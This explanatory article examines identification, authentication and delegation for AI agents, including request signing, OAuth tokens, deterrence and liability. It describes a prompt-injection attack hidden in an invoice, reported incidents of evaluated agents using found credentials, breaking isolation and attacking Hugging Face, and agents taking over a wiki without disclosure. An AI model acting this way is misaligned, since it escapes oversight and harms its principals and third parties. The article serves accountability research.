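# Should AI agents have to identify themselves? Accountability, anonymity and the surveillance of AI use

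## What does it mean to identify an AI agent?

An AI agent is software that acts on someone's behalf with little step-by-step direction. It can buy goods, write to people, call other programs and move money. Most current agents are language models with access to tools such as a web browser or a payment service. Because agents can use the same websites and accounts as people, the other party often cannot tell who sent the agent, or even that it is software. Identifying an agent means giving the other party some of this information. Engineers, companies and governments disagree about how much an agent should have to disclose and who may require it.

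Suppose a woman named Ruth gives her agent three errands. It looks up the treatment of a stigmatised illness on a medical information site, buys a $14 paperback from an online bookshop, and transfers $9,000 from her bank account to someone else's.

Ruth is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The operator (many papers say "deployer") is the company that runs the agent and serves it to her. The medical site, the bookshop and the bank are counterparties, the parties the agent deals with. A counterparty is also a tool provider if it offers a service that the agent calls to do its work, such as software, data or computing power. The medical site becomes one if the agent fetches its articles through a programming interface. One party can hold several roles. If Ruth runs a downloaded model on her own computer, she is both operator and principal, with no company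 between her and the bookshop.

There is no sharp line between agents and other AI systems. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues), a white paper OpenAI published in December 2023, treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on how complex a system's goals and surroundings are, how well it adapts, and how far it gets without supervision. But no agent has legal personhood, as *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out, so its legal standing has to come from a person or organisation behind it.

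### Four levels of disclosure

A counterparty that asks an agent to identify itself could be asking whether it is an AI, which operator runs it, which instance of it is acting, or which person or organization it is acting for.

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the agent configured from it, the running process, and the authority delegated by a principal. The same configuration can run as thousands of simultaneous processes, so the name of the model or product does little to identify Ruth's agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance as roughly one user's chat session. On that definition, Ruth's three errands come from one instance if she types them into one conversation, and from three if she opens a new session for each. How long an identifier lasts is therefore a design choice, and a good deal of her privacy depends on it.

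| What the agent discloses | What the medical site learns | What the bookshop learns | What the bank learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is an AI | Software is reading the article | Perhaps no person looked at the order | The customer did not type the instruction herself |
| Its operator | Whose product is asking, which says little about Ruth if the operator has many users | Which company to contact if the agent misbehaves | Whose safeguards stood between Ruth and the transfer |
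| Its instance | Two questions about the illness came from the same agent | The same agent placed an earlier order | Which run to look for in the operator's logs |
| Its principal | Ruth asked about this illness | A name that it may need for delivery anyway | Whether the agent acts for the account holder or for someone else |

A service can have the information in one row of the table without having the information in the rows above it. Ruth's bank has already verified her identity under know-your-customer (KYC) law. If the agent logs in with her password, the bank knows exactly who the principal is but doesn't know that an AI is acting. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, observe that services which already authenticate their users will by default attribute an agent's actions to the user. Borrowed credentials are common inside companies too. By figures that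 Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations give agents identities of their own, and the rest let them share access keys or inherit those of human staff. The medical site, by contrast, can know that a certain operator's AI is reading its pages but know nothing about Ruth.

### Who is asking, and who answers for it

The word "identity" tends to blur together several questions about the $9,000 transfer. Identification establishes which agent is making the request. Authentication checks that the request really comes from that agent and not from an impostor using its code. The next section explains the signatures and credentials used for this check. Authorisation concerns whether the agent may move this sum to this account. Accountability concerns who has to answer if the money goes astray. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry separate questions about identification,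 authentication, authorisation and the auditing of what agents do in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Answering one of these questions often doesn't help answer another. Flanagan (2026) wrote *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* after a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. She notes that knowing which software is making a request does very little to establish whether it should be allowed to make it. A service can also establish that an agent has authority to do something without learning who gave it that authority. The bookshop has most of what it needs once the payment clears, and it uses Ruth's name mainly to address the parcel. The bank does need to know that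 the account holder approved the transfer. A delegation proof, a checkable record of what a principal has authorised and within what limits, would be better evidence of that than the name of the agent's software.

In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) define accountability for agents as a reliable path from an action to a definite legal principal, which can be opened only through due legal process. They distinguish this from observing what agents do, giving them public reputations, and blocking harmful actions in advance, which are often mistaken for accountability. They argue that all three are useful but that none gives the victim of a fraud or a broken contract anyone to sue, since even perfect observation of an anonymous actor doesn't identify a defendant. They also concede that the path may end at a straw man, a definite person who is not the one responsible.

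The argument is a good one for legally serious harm, but it does not show that the defendant must be Ruth. Shavit and colleagues ask only that at least one person, company or other legal entity be accountable for each uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. If the operator accepts liability for misdirected transfers and compensates the person who lost money, that person may never need to know who Ruth is. If the operator is insolvent, or Ruth is running the software herself, the victim does need to know who the principal is.

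### Anonymous, pseudonymous, unlinkable

Privacy engineers settled much of the relevant vocabulary well before language models. In *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010) define a person as anonymous when an observer cannot sufficiently pick her out from the set of people who might have acted, called her anonymity set. If Ruth's operator has five million customers and the medical site knows nothing else about the query, her anonymity set is five million people. If the operator serves only the patients of one clinic, the set is a few hundred, even though the agent has disclosed the same information. Pfitzmann and Hansen assume that observers forget nothing, so the anonymity set for a given act can shrink but never grow.

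A pseudonym is a stable code that stands for a person without naming her. If the agent shows the bookshop the same code on every visit, the shop can recognise a returning customer, build a purchase history and refuse service after a dispute.

Unlinkability is a separate property. Two actions are unlinkable when an observer cannot sufficiently tell whether they are related, for instance by having the same author. Pfitzmann and Hansen consider two messages from *n* possible senders unlinkable if the probability that one person sent both stays close to 1/*n*. For Ruth's illness query and her bank transfer, that would be about one in five million. If the agent attaches the same identifier to both, anyone who sees the two records can be nearly certain that they belong together. Since the bank knows whose account it debited, the medical query can then be linked to Ruth's name, even though the medical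 site never asked for it. A pairwise pseudonym, which differs for each service, prevents that particular match and still lets each service recognise the agent when it returns.

An agent identifier that contains no personal data can still end someone's anonymity, so a promise that agents will carry "only a number" gives little assurance unless we know who else sees the same number.

### Binding is not disclosure

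Chan and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on infrastructure, define identity binding as authenticating a legal identity and then linking it to an agent or to the agent's actions. The counterparty learns nothing from either step. They compare the result to a car's licence plate, which connects the car to its driver through a registry. Ruth's operator could check her passport once, store the link between her and a code, and send the bookshop only the code. The shop would know that somebody could trace the agent to a person, but not who that person was.

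He and colleagues base their whole proposal on this separation. They describe a national system in China in which one government agency holds the principal's verified identity and another holds the link between the agent and a pseudonym. Neither agency can identify the principal on its own, but a state that compels both can. This is a form of identity escrow, in which a third party can reveal a hidden identity when set conditions are met. A later section examines how well such arrangements work.

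Disclosure is also possible without binding. An agent can announce that it acts for Ruth when no one has checked, and a counterparty that accepts this learns a name but has no assurance that the claim is true. Even a well-verified agent need not disclose everything it could prove. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) formalizes this by defining an agent's total identity as the union of what identifies it across all the domains where it operates, and its profile in any one domain as only the identifiers it chooses to disclose there.

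Binding creates risks even if disclosure never follows, because someone has to collect and keep identity data that thieves may steal or a government may demand. If Ruth worries about what the bookshop's marketing department will do with her data, a bound agent with a pairwise pseudonym should satisfy her. But hiding her name from the shop doesn't help if she worries about the state or a breach at the operator, since those risks come from the binding itself.

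### Four rules behind "optional" and "mandatory"

People who argue over whether identification should be optional or mandatory may have any of these rules in mind:

- Identification is never required. The bank, the shop and the medical site may not make it a condition of dealing with Ruth's agent, or give the agent worse terms for staying silent.
- The user chooses. Ruth may have her agent identify itself, and counterparties may treat identified agents better, but they still serve the others.
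- The counterparty may require identification for some actions. The bank can refuse the $9,000 transfer until it knows who is behind the agent, while the medical site answers without asking.
- The law requires identification of all agents, on every errand, whatever the counterparty would have preferred.

In practice, arrangements mix these. KYC law, for example, requires banks to verify their customers, so the demand reaches Ruth from a counterparty that had no choice about making it. A rule also means little unless it specifies a level of disclosure. One can consistently hold that the law should require every agent to admit to being an AI, that large payments call for a verified principal, and that nobody should have to give a name to read about an illness. Much of the apparent disagreement about "mandatory ID for agents" arises because people picture different levels of disclosure. Later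 sections address the real disagreement that remains by weighing the case for each default.

### Where the proposal came from

Most of this debate starts from a compromise on optional identification in section 4.6 ("Attributability") of the OpenAI white paper. The section begins with harms that neither the user nor the operator is going to prevent, such as a criminal using an agent to scam strangers. He might be deterred if victims could probably trace the agent back to him. Shavit and colleagues therefore suggest giving each agent instance a unique identifier, modeled on business registration, with information about the principal and other details relevant to accountability. They would keep it optional and allow anonymity in many circumstances, to limit "potentially harmful surveillance of AI usage". In high-stakes interactions, though, third parties, including tool providers, could demand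 identification before proceeding.

The proposal is about a paragraph long and explains "high-stakes" only through two examples: interactions that involve private data and interactions that involve financial transactions. Read literally, these cover all of Ruth's errands. Buying the paperback is a financial transaction, and asking about her own illness involves private data, although surveillance would hurt her most on that errand. Shavit and colleagues also do not settle who decides that the stakes are high. They acknowledge that criminals will have strong reasons to forge identifiers, as they already do with identity checks in finance. They also point out that some victims never meet the agent. Someone whose computer is compromised by an exploit that an agent helped to write never had a chance to ask for identification. They leave open how to verify an agent's identity in practice, and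 whether existing institutions such as certificate authorities, which vouch for websites, could be adapted to do it.

Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, developed the idea further with various co-authors. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes identifiers that show whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. Chan and his colleagues explain that a designer must choose which of the agent's outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent is present. They also warn that once agents act for people across many activities, information about the agents may also be information about their users.

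*IDs for AI Systems*, later in 2024, turned this into a rough specification. It defines an ID as a container for an identifier and a set of attributes, where the identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance. Chan and colleagues explain why existing codes are not enough. An access token for a hotel-booking service, for example, identifies a user or a device only to that service. If an agent malfunctions and starts to spam discussion forums, each forum can revoke its token, but the agent moves on to the next. With a common ID, several forums could report the same agent to its operator, who could shut it down. That benefit depends on different services recognising the same agent, which would also let them assemble a record of Ruth's afternoon. The paper is correspondingly cautious, favouring limited experiments where AI systems can have a large impact, such as in making payments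 or contacting people. It suggests that services might slow down agents without IDs but should still serve them, a milder approach than the 2023 proposal, under which a third party could refuse to deal with them at all.

The 2025 paper on infrastructure then separated the agent ID from identity binding. In the OpenAI version, the identifier had included information about the principal. In the 2025 paper, an ID needed only a unique code for the instance, and linking it to a verified person was optional. This seems the most useful step in the sequence, because a counterparty can demand one without the other.

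It also left open where IDs should be required, what they should include, and when they should link to information that identifies the user. Another open question was which actions can sensibly carry an ID, since nobody is likely to attach one to every mouse click. If an intermediary holds the names, rules would also be needed on who may ask for them and on what grounds. The 2024 papers had added the problem of people who run agents themselves. They have no operator to issue an ID, so an ID requirement could lock them out of services.

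Official work has begun with an easier case, agents inside enterprises, where an organisation has more control over the agents and the systems they reach. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues limits the initial effort to these agents and asks for comments on, among much else, how to bind an agent's identity to a human's. According to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, more than 600 formal responses were submitted and NIST plans a demonstration project. The initial effort excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it doesn't cover Ruth's agent visiting a bookshop for the first time. The paper says later rounds could take up agents that belong to individuals.

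## How can an agent prove who runs it and whom it acts for?

When a browser, an app or an AI agent requests a page from a website, it sends a line of text, the User-Agent string, that names the software making the request. Ruth's agent could put its operator's product name there, as many agents do. But anyone can put any name in that line, so a bookshop that admits requests bearing a reputable name will also admit a stranger's scraper that uses the same name. Honest agents may also have reasons to give a different name. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, note that an agent driving the Chromium browser may want to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, even if it would also like the site to tell it apart from a person.

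Some operators publish a list of their agents' network addresses. These are harder to fake, but agents often run on rented cloud servers, and the cloud company owns the addresses and lists them as its own, so a website may learn little about the operator from an address. An operator could instead agree on a password with each website. Meunier and Major think this works for a few selected partners but not for an agent that might visit any site, and each additional site that holds the password is another place it can leak from.

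### Signing a web request

Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. They wrote their draft for Web Bot Auth, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It takes HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing chosen parts of a web request, and applies it to bots and agents. If Ruth's operator and the bookshop both use it, this is what happens:

1. The operator generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. Anyone who has the public key can check those signatures but cannot make new ones.
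2. The operator publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a standard location on its website.
3. When Ruth's agent requests a page, the operator's software signs the bookshop's domain name, the web address of the operator's key directory, the time, an expiry time and a code for the key it used. It attaches the signature to the request.
4. The bookshop reads the directory's address from the request and fetches the public key over an encrypted connection, unless it has a recent copy. It then checks the signature and the expiry time. The check fails if someone has altered a signed part or used a different key.

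A scraper can copy the directory's address into its requests, but it can't produce a signature that matches a key in that directory. Meunier and Major therefore forbid sites to base any decision on the address until they have confirmed that the directory there publishes the key that signed the request. They also require sites to look up each key by its code and the address together. If the bookshop had fetched an attacker's key from the attacker's own directory and then looked keys up by code alone, the attacker could sign with that key while naming Ruth's operator. The bookshop would blame the operator, which would have no way of noticing the impersonation.

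How much a signature proves depends on which parts of the request it covers. The draft's minimum ties a signature to a website, not to a particular request, so anyone who obtains one can attach it to other requests to the same site until it expires. The signature in the draft's sample request lasts just over three hours, and the recommended maximum is 24 hours. This hardly matters for a page about a paperback, but at a bank, a signature made for a balance enquiry would also verify on a request to move $9,000. The bank would want the signature to cover the type of request, the page address and a digest of the contents, which is a short code that changes if anyone edits the amount or the payee. The draft makes all of these optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages. A bank can also ask for a one-time number in each signature so that it can detect reuse.

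All of this normally identifies the operator but not the user, because the operator signs with the same key for every customer. The omission is deliberate. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person would make that person easy to track, and they leave both delegation and the authentication of human users outside the protocol.

A valid signature shows that someone who holds a key published at a certain web address signed the covered parts of the request, though someone else may have copied the signature and sent it again. It doesn't establish who the operator is unless the bookshop already knows which company the address belongs to. If someone registered the domain yesterday, the bookshop can only recognise the same party when it comes back. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up another. The draft doesn't try to stop this, because Meunier and Major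 designed it for honest clients that want to be recognised. *HTTP Signature-Key Header* (Hardt and Meunier, 2026) makes room for signers with no published identity by letting a request carry a pseudonymous key. That might suit Ruth if she ran the agent herself.

### Granting limited authority

The agent needs a delegation proof to show the bank that Ruth wants the money moved, because an operator's signature can't show this. If she gave the agent her password instead, it could do everything she can do at the bank, under her name. Fisher (2026) warns against this practice in *Back to the Future*, a post for NIST. The Japanese technology site @IT reports his concern that shared credentials obscure who carried out an action, which creates legal and privacy problems in finance and medicine as well as a security risk.

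The usual alternative is OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens where you choose whether an app may read your calendar. Ruth signs in to the service that holds her data and approves a particular kind of access. The service then gives the app an access token, a code that the app sends with each request. The app never receives her password, and the token allows only the access she approved. OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth, adds an ID token with information about the person who signed in.

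South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, adapt this system to agents. Ruth signs in to an identity provider and registers her agent there. The design then uses three tokens:

- Her ID token carries information about her, as in any everyday login.
- An agent-ID token describes the agent. It may hold only a unique identifier, or also details such as what the agent can and cannot do.
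- A delegation token, which Ruth signs, states what the agent may do for her, until when, and where a service can check whether she has revoked it. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by including a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each, so nobody can detach it and use it for another agent.

The bank can verify all three before it acts. The token can also keep a counterparty from overestimating what the agent can do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a doctor and gives it a video assessment, but the agent can only read text. It notes that it did not use all the available information, and the doctor overlooks the note. If the agent's credentials had stated this limit, the portal could have asked a human to review the video.

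The hard part is turning what Ruth wants into limits that a computer can enforce. South and colleagues consider plain-language instructions too unreliable to be the only safeguard, because a model can misread them and an attacker can manipulate it into ignoring them. They prefer rules, enforced by conventional software, that limit which resources an agent can reach. A language model could draft these rules from Ruth's request for her to check before they took effect. This works well for a bank transfer, where an account, a payee and a maximum sum cover nearly everything that matters. It is much less promising for a request like "sort out my finances". The agent could ask her before each doubtful step, but people who see too many approval requests start to click yes without reading, an objection Fisher also raises.

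### Credentials without a central provider

In the OpenID design, services generally depend on one identity provider to issue and validate tokens, and that provider may be able to log which services Ruth's agent uses. Verifiable credentials avoid some of this. An issuer, such as a bank or a government office, signs a statement about Ruth or her agent. The agent keeps the statement and presents it when needed, and the counterparty checks the signature. In Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank compares such a credential to a sealed letter of authority that someone can check even offline.

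The agent can also disclose only some of the claims in a credential. The bookshop could learn that the agent may spend up to $20 without learning Ruth's name. (A later section explains zero-knowledge proofs and anonymous tokens, which go further.) But South and colleagues say that much of OpenID Connect's well-tested software for renewing and revoking tokens would have to be rebuilt for verifiable credentials. They expect systems to combine the two, for example by putting a credential inside an ordinary token.

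Under some proposals, agents don't need an identifier issued by a company. The holder of a decentralised identifier creates it from her own key pair, and a public registry, often a blockchain, shows which public key currently belongs to it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* defends this approach on the grounds that people can copy and retire agents at machine speed, across platforms that share no registrar. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a working version, described in *AgentDID*. The verifying agent sends a fresh random number, which the other agent must sign together with its credential, so an impostor can't reuse a recording of an earlier exchange. The verifier also tests the agent's current condition, such as its context and workload, because a credential issued last week can't show whether the agent is still fit to do the job. On an Ethereum test network, delays were in the range of seconds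 and fees were below one US dollar. Ruth might accept those delays and fees for a $9,000 transfer but probably not for looking up an article.

The bank cannot tell from a decentralised identifier alone whom it is dealing with, because anyone can create as many of them as they like. It learns something about Ruth only from a credential whose issuer it trusts, and Xu and colleagues assume that issuers do their job correctly.

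### Handing the job to a sub-agent

Agents increasingly delegate work to other agents. Ruth's agent might pass the transfer to a specialised payments agent that another company runs. Under a widely accepted rule, an agent can't pass on more authority than it has. If Ruth allowed one payment of $9,000, the payments agent can't receive authority for $10,000 or for a second payee. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of OpenID Connect, requires a service to validate the entire chain of delegations and check that nobody broke this rule. It also recommends time limits.

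This rule is hard for the bank to verify. According to *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, ordinary access tokens typically carry a list of permissions fixed at the start. Whether a later agent stayed within an earlier one's limits often depends on the token issuer's policy, and an outside party can't confirm it from the token alone. The bank may also have no existing agreement with the company whose systems issued the authority. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles a single delegation well but that no deployed standard verifies longer chains. Extra web signatures don't solve the problem either. Web Bot Auth permits several signatures on one request, but Meunier and Major state that a signature placed over another one does not express delegation or consent.

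An agent's authority also has to end, and a token with an expiry time ends it automatically. Revocation ends it sooner, but only if the counterparty checks whether the token is still valid, which takes time and reveals where the agent is to whoever answers. Web Bot Auth has no revocation. An operator whose key is stolen can delete it from its directory, but sites keep accepting the key until their saved copies expire. The draft's sample directory allows sites to keep a copy for 24 hours.

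### The $9,000 transfer from start to finish

The following sequence combines South and colleagues' tokens with a Web Bot Auth signature. A bank could arrange it differently, for instance by acting as the identity provider itself.

At 3:00 pm Ruth signs a delegation token that lets her agent send one payment of up to $9,000 from her account to her builder's account before 6:00, and lets it pass the job on once. At 3:02 her agent gives the payments agent a narrower token for the same payment, valid for ten minutes. The payments agent sends the request to the bank with both tokens attached. The payments agent's company signs the request, including a digest of the amount and payee.

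The bank checks this signature against the company's published key. It then checks that each token, starting with Ruth's, is genuine, still valid and grants no more authority than the one before. It also checks that the person in Ruth's ID token is the account holder and that the payment is within the limits she set. It can still run its usual fraud checks or ask Ruth to confirm on her phone. If she withdraws her permission at 3:05, a bank that checks only expiry times will still pay until 3:12, while one that checks for revocation will refuse.

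| Party | What it sees | What it has reason to store |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | The limits she approved and the result | A copy of her delegation token |
| Identity provider | Her sign-in, her agent's registration and, if the bank asks it to validate tokens, that the agent is dealing with this bank | Her identity details, the registration and a log of checks |
| Operator | Her instructions and everything else in the conversation | The conversation, the tokens and which instance acted |
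| Payments company | The amount, the payee and whatever the tokens reveal about Ruth | The narrower token and the signed request |
| Bank | Her account, the payment, both companies and the chain of authority, but not the conversation | The payment record, the tokens and the result of each check |
| Builder | A payment from Ruth, probably with no sign that an agent sent it | A line on a bank statement |

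No one in the table has a full record of the payment, so if it goes wrong, an investigator has to match records from at least three companies that may have kept them in different forms. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, proposes common audit records and receipts that would let someone reconstruct everything from the user's intent to the final action. But others could then trace the payment back to Ruth's original instruction, which only her operator needed to see.

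### Valid proof, wrong result

The bank's checks show only that somebody held the right keys and tokens, so a thief who steals those can pass them. Ordinary access tokens work for whoever presents them. A technique called DPoP ties a token to a private key, so a stolen token is of little use unless the thief has the key too. Agents may also find credentials that nobody meant them to have. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes an incident in which OpenAI agents, during cybersecurity evaluations, found working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and passed access information to one another. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had set up a channel between them, and that around 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

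An agent can also misuse authority it really has. Suppose the builder's invoice arrives by email, and an attacker has hidden text in it that tells the agent to pay a different account, an attack known as prompt injection. If Ruth's token names the builder's account, the bank will refuse the payment. If the token allows the agent to "pay this month's invoices, up to $9,000 in total", the attacker gets the money and every signature is genuine. Security engineers call a program tricked in this way a confused deputy. South and colleagues rightly describe strict resource limits as a safety net, since even a deceived agent can't exceed them. But loose limits still leave room for theft, and Ruth wanted an agent partly so that she wouldn't have to specify every payment.

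None of these mechanisms is used when the agent works in a browser where Ruth has already logged in to her bank. The agent uses her existing session, so to the bank it appears to be Ruth. Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay* describes a product from the password manager 1Password that fills in a login for Anthropic's Claude after the user gives biometric approval, without showing the password to the model. This protects the password, but as described, the website still receives an ordinary login by the user. Fisher has similar worries about agents that run on someone's computer with all the powers of that person's account, and he suggests confining them to sealed-off environments. He thinks work on distinguishing consumers from their agents is at an early stage, including at the FIDO Alliance, which develops passkeys.

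An operator typically uses the same web key for all its customers' agents, so the key can't distinguish one running copy of the software from another. If one copy out of ten thousand goes wrong, a bank that blocks the key also locks out the other 9,999. SPIFFE, a system already used in cloud computing, solves part of the problem by checking certain properties of each running process and then giving it its own short-lived certificate. Otsuka and colleagues observe that the certificate shows that a trusted process is running but can't guarantee what the process will do next. They add that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies, so ensuring that only one instance uses an identity requires tying that identity to particular hardware.

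### The standards at the end of 2026

Engineers took up this last problem at IETF 127, the organisation's November meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan reports that a joint session of two working groups, OAuth and Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), discussed how loosely OAuth has distinguished between a piece of software and an instance of it. OAuth's client identifiers date from a time when the distinction mattered less. If an agent creates a sub-agent for part of a task, it is unclear which of the two the identifier should refer to, or how much the service they connect to needs to know.

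Web request signing is further along than other agent-specific work. The September draft is a working group document intended to become a standard, though it can still change. Meunier and Major allow for existing deployments that use an older format, so some operators haven't waited for the standard.

Delegation has attracted more proposals and is less settled. In June the OAuth group had seven drafts on delegation alone, and participants wondered whether to combine them or whether it was too early (IETF, 2026). *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) defines no new protocol and explains how to apply existing ones. Its co-authors include engineers at OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and the identity company Okta. According to minutes of a discussion with the WIMSE group, the draft's presenters reasoned that AI is software and nobody is starting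 from scratch (IETF, 2026). This seems right for a company's agents on its own servers but is less convincing for chains that cross company boundaries, where the gaps described above remain.

Work on traceability has made less progress. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) proposed work on common records of who initiated an action and under what authority. The IETF's document history shows that the request was unsuccessful in July, but an exploratory session on the subject was held in San Francisco. Flanagan expects that deciding when to use these mechanisms and what information to send through them will be at least as hard as building them.

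Companies have moved faster internally. An employee can currently let an application give an agent an access token without the employer's identity system recording it. Okta's Cross App Access, an extension of OAuth, sends such requests through that system, which can limit and log them. SC Media's *No more blind trust* reports that early adopters include 25 companies and that the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to tools, has made Cross App Access an official extension. Okta sells identity software and so has an interest in this solution, but the extension is open to its competitors.

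NIST has widened its work from enterprise agents to consumer ones like Ruth's. In September, NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, these would give each agent its own identity, separate from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it, with access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't satisfy every principle.

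Eichholtzer reached a similar result in November when she assessed how well existing public systems could handle agents that deal with government services. She rated them strong at authenticating the person who approves an action and partly able to establish whom an agent acts for. She listed the means of confirming that a particular action falls within the agent's authority as "to be built".

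## Does making agents identifiable reduce harm?

A counterparty can use signatures and tokens to check who runs an agent and what it is authorized to do. This reduces harm only if someone acts differently as a result. A scammer may decide the risk is too high, or a victim may get their money back. A shop may find out that one person controls hundreds of new customer accounts. Website operators may discover that the same agent has caused trouble on all their sites, and whoever runs it may be able to shut it down without stopping other people's agents. These effects need different levels of disclosure, so an ID rule can achieve one of them without achieving the others.

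### The arithmetic of deterrence

Shavit and colleagues hoped that traceable agents would put scammers off. The usual way to examine such a hope goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 analysed crime as a gamble. Let *B* be what the scammer gains, *S* the penalty, and *p* the chance that someone traces him and makes him pay it. If he cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, the scam stops being worth his while when

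*p* × *S* > *B*

If he gains $2,000 and the penalty is $20,000, *p*, the chance that he is penalised, must exceed 10% to deter him. If he must also hand back the $2,000, the threshold falls to about 9.1%. A heavier penalty lowers the threshold only if he can pay it. If he owns just $5,000 and doesn't risk prison, *p* must exceed 40%.

An ID rule acts on only part of *p*, the product of four chances: that someone notices the harm, that the agent is traceable, that the trace names the real principal, and that someone then takes action. Suppose victims notice half of these scams, 60% of traces lead to the real culprit, and the police or a court act on 30% of those. The product of these three chances is 9%, so if one agent in five is traceable, *p* is 1.8%. Making every agent traceable raises *p* fivefold to 9%, but the scam still pays. If the authorities also acted on 40% of the cases, *p* would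 reach 12% and the scam would no longer pay. These figures are illustrative, but real ones would multiply in the same way, so even perfect identification achieves little where nobody notices the harm or nobody pursues it.

Agents also make small frauds easy to repeat. Someone could have an agent cheat 1,000 people out of $2 each, for the same total gain of $2,000. If one successful trace brings the full penalty, and each victim has an independent chance of causing one, that chance needs to be only about 1 in 9,500 for *p* to reach 10%. But hardly anyone pursues $2, and an investigator with a single complaint has little reason to look into it. An identifier that all the victims can see would help a good deal, because investigators could tell that a thousand petty complaints concern the same agent.

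Accidents fit the formula less well, because nobody profits when an agent misreads an invoice and pays the wrong builder. But a company can save money by skimping on testing and monitoring, so *B* can also stand for those savings, and *S* for what the company would owe if something went wrong. On that reading, the operator's identity is usually the one that matters.

### Who pays the victim?

Only attribution gives the victim a legal remedy, according to He and colleagues, who work for organisations behind the Chinese identity system their paper describes. A court needs to link the action to the agent, and the agent to a definite legal principal.

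Prevention sometimes leaves no loss to compensate, as when Ruth's bank refuses to pay any account but her builder's. For some harms, prevention also protects people much better than damages do, since damages can't make people forget what they have read about her illness. He and colleagues base their case on the harms that prevention doesn't stop, and they are surely right that there will be some. How much identification those harms justify depends on how many there are.

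Insurance is a more direct challenge, because it can compensate a victim when nobody knows who did the damage. In the UK, people injured by hit-and-run drivers can claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund. A levy on operators could fund a similar scheme for losses that agents cause. A policy could also cover an individual agent. Chan and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on infrastructure, mention that an insurance company might take on some responsibility for an agent's actions. The bookshop would then need proof of the agent's cover and its limit, but not a name.

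Insurance and compensation funds still need some identification. An insurer that knows nothing about its customers has to charge careful and careless ones the same premium, so it will probably want to know who they are. A compensation fund has to establish that an agent caused the loss, or it will attract invented claims. If the fund pays for everything, nobody has much reason to be careful. The British scheme is affordable partly because most drivers have number plates and their own insurance.

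Under operator liability, the operator pays the victim. It can recover the money from Ruth under its contract if she was at fault, but bears the cost itself if its software was. This rightly puts some of the pressure on the operator, because it can make her agent less likely to follow hidden instructions in emails, and Ruth can't do much about that. But an operator that has to pay for its customers' scams will start checking who its customers are, so identity binding may return as a business decision even if no law requires it.

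A victim can get a legal remedy without attribution, but someone able to pay must be responsible for the harm the agent causes. That can be an operator, an insurer or a fund. Tracing the principal matters most when nobody else can compensate the victim, and even then it helps only if the principal has money.

### Counting, linking and stopping agents

If the bookshop gives each new customer a $5 voucher, a man who sends it 400 agents can collect $2,000. This is a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many users. Agent identifiers don't prevent it, because he can give each agent a different one. The shop needs to know that one person is behind all 400. It could learn this from a pairwise pseudonym tied to the man rather than to each agent, without learning his name.

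Banning someone raises the same difficulty. He and colleagues concede that if agents carry no lasting code for the person behind them, a platform can't keep out someone it has banned, because that person can register another agent. Their system solves this by letting a central registry revoke a person's credentials without naming them. But this also lets the registry disable all of a person's agents, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the rules for appealing a revocation are unsettled.

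When an agent makes copies of itself, investigators can have trouble connecting them. In their 2024 proposal for AI IDs, Chan and colleagues imagine a user who orders a personalised influence campaign. One instance creates many others, each working on a single target, so the conversations look unrelated to the targets. If each new instance's ID refers back to the instance that created it, an investigator who finds one can find the rest. The ID could also link to a record of earlier incidents, much as an aircraft's tail number leads to its maintenance history.

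Signed operator identifiers might have saved investigators work in a 2026 case. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers had to rebuild the deleted pages from the edit history, and OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. If the posts had carried a signed identifier, any reader could have known whose agents wrote them, and other websites could have searched their records for the same identifier. Someone would still have had to find the posts first, on a wiki that almost nobody used.

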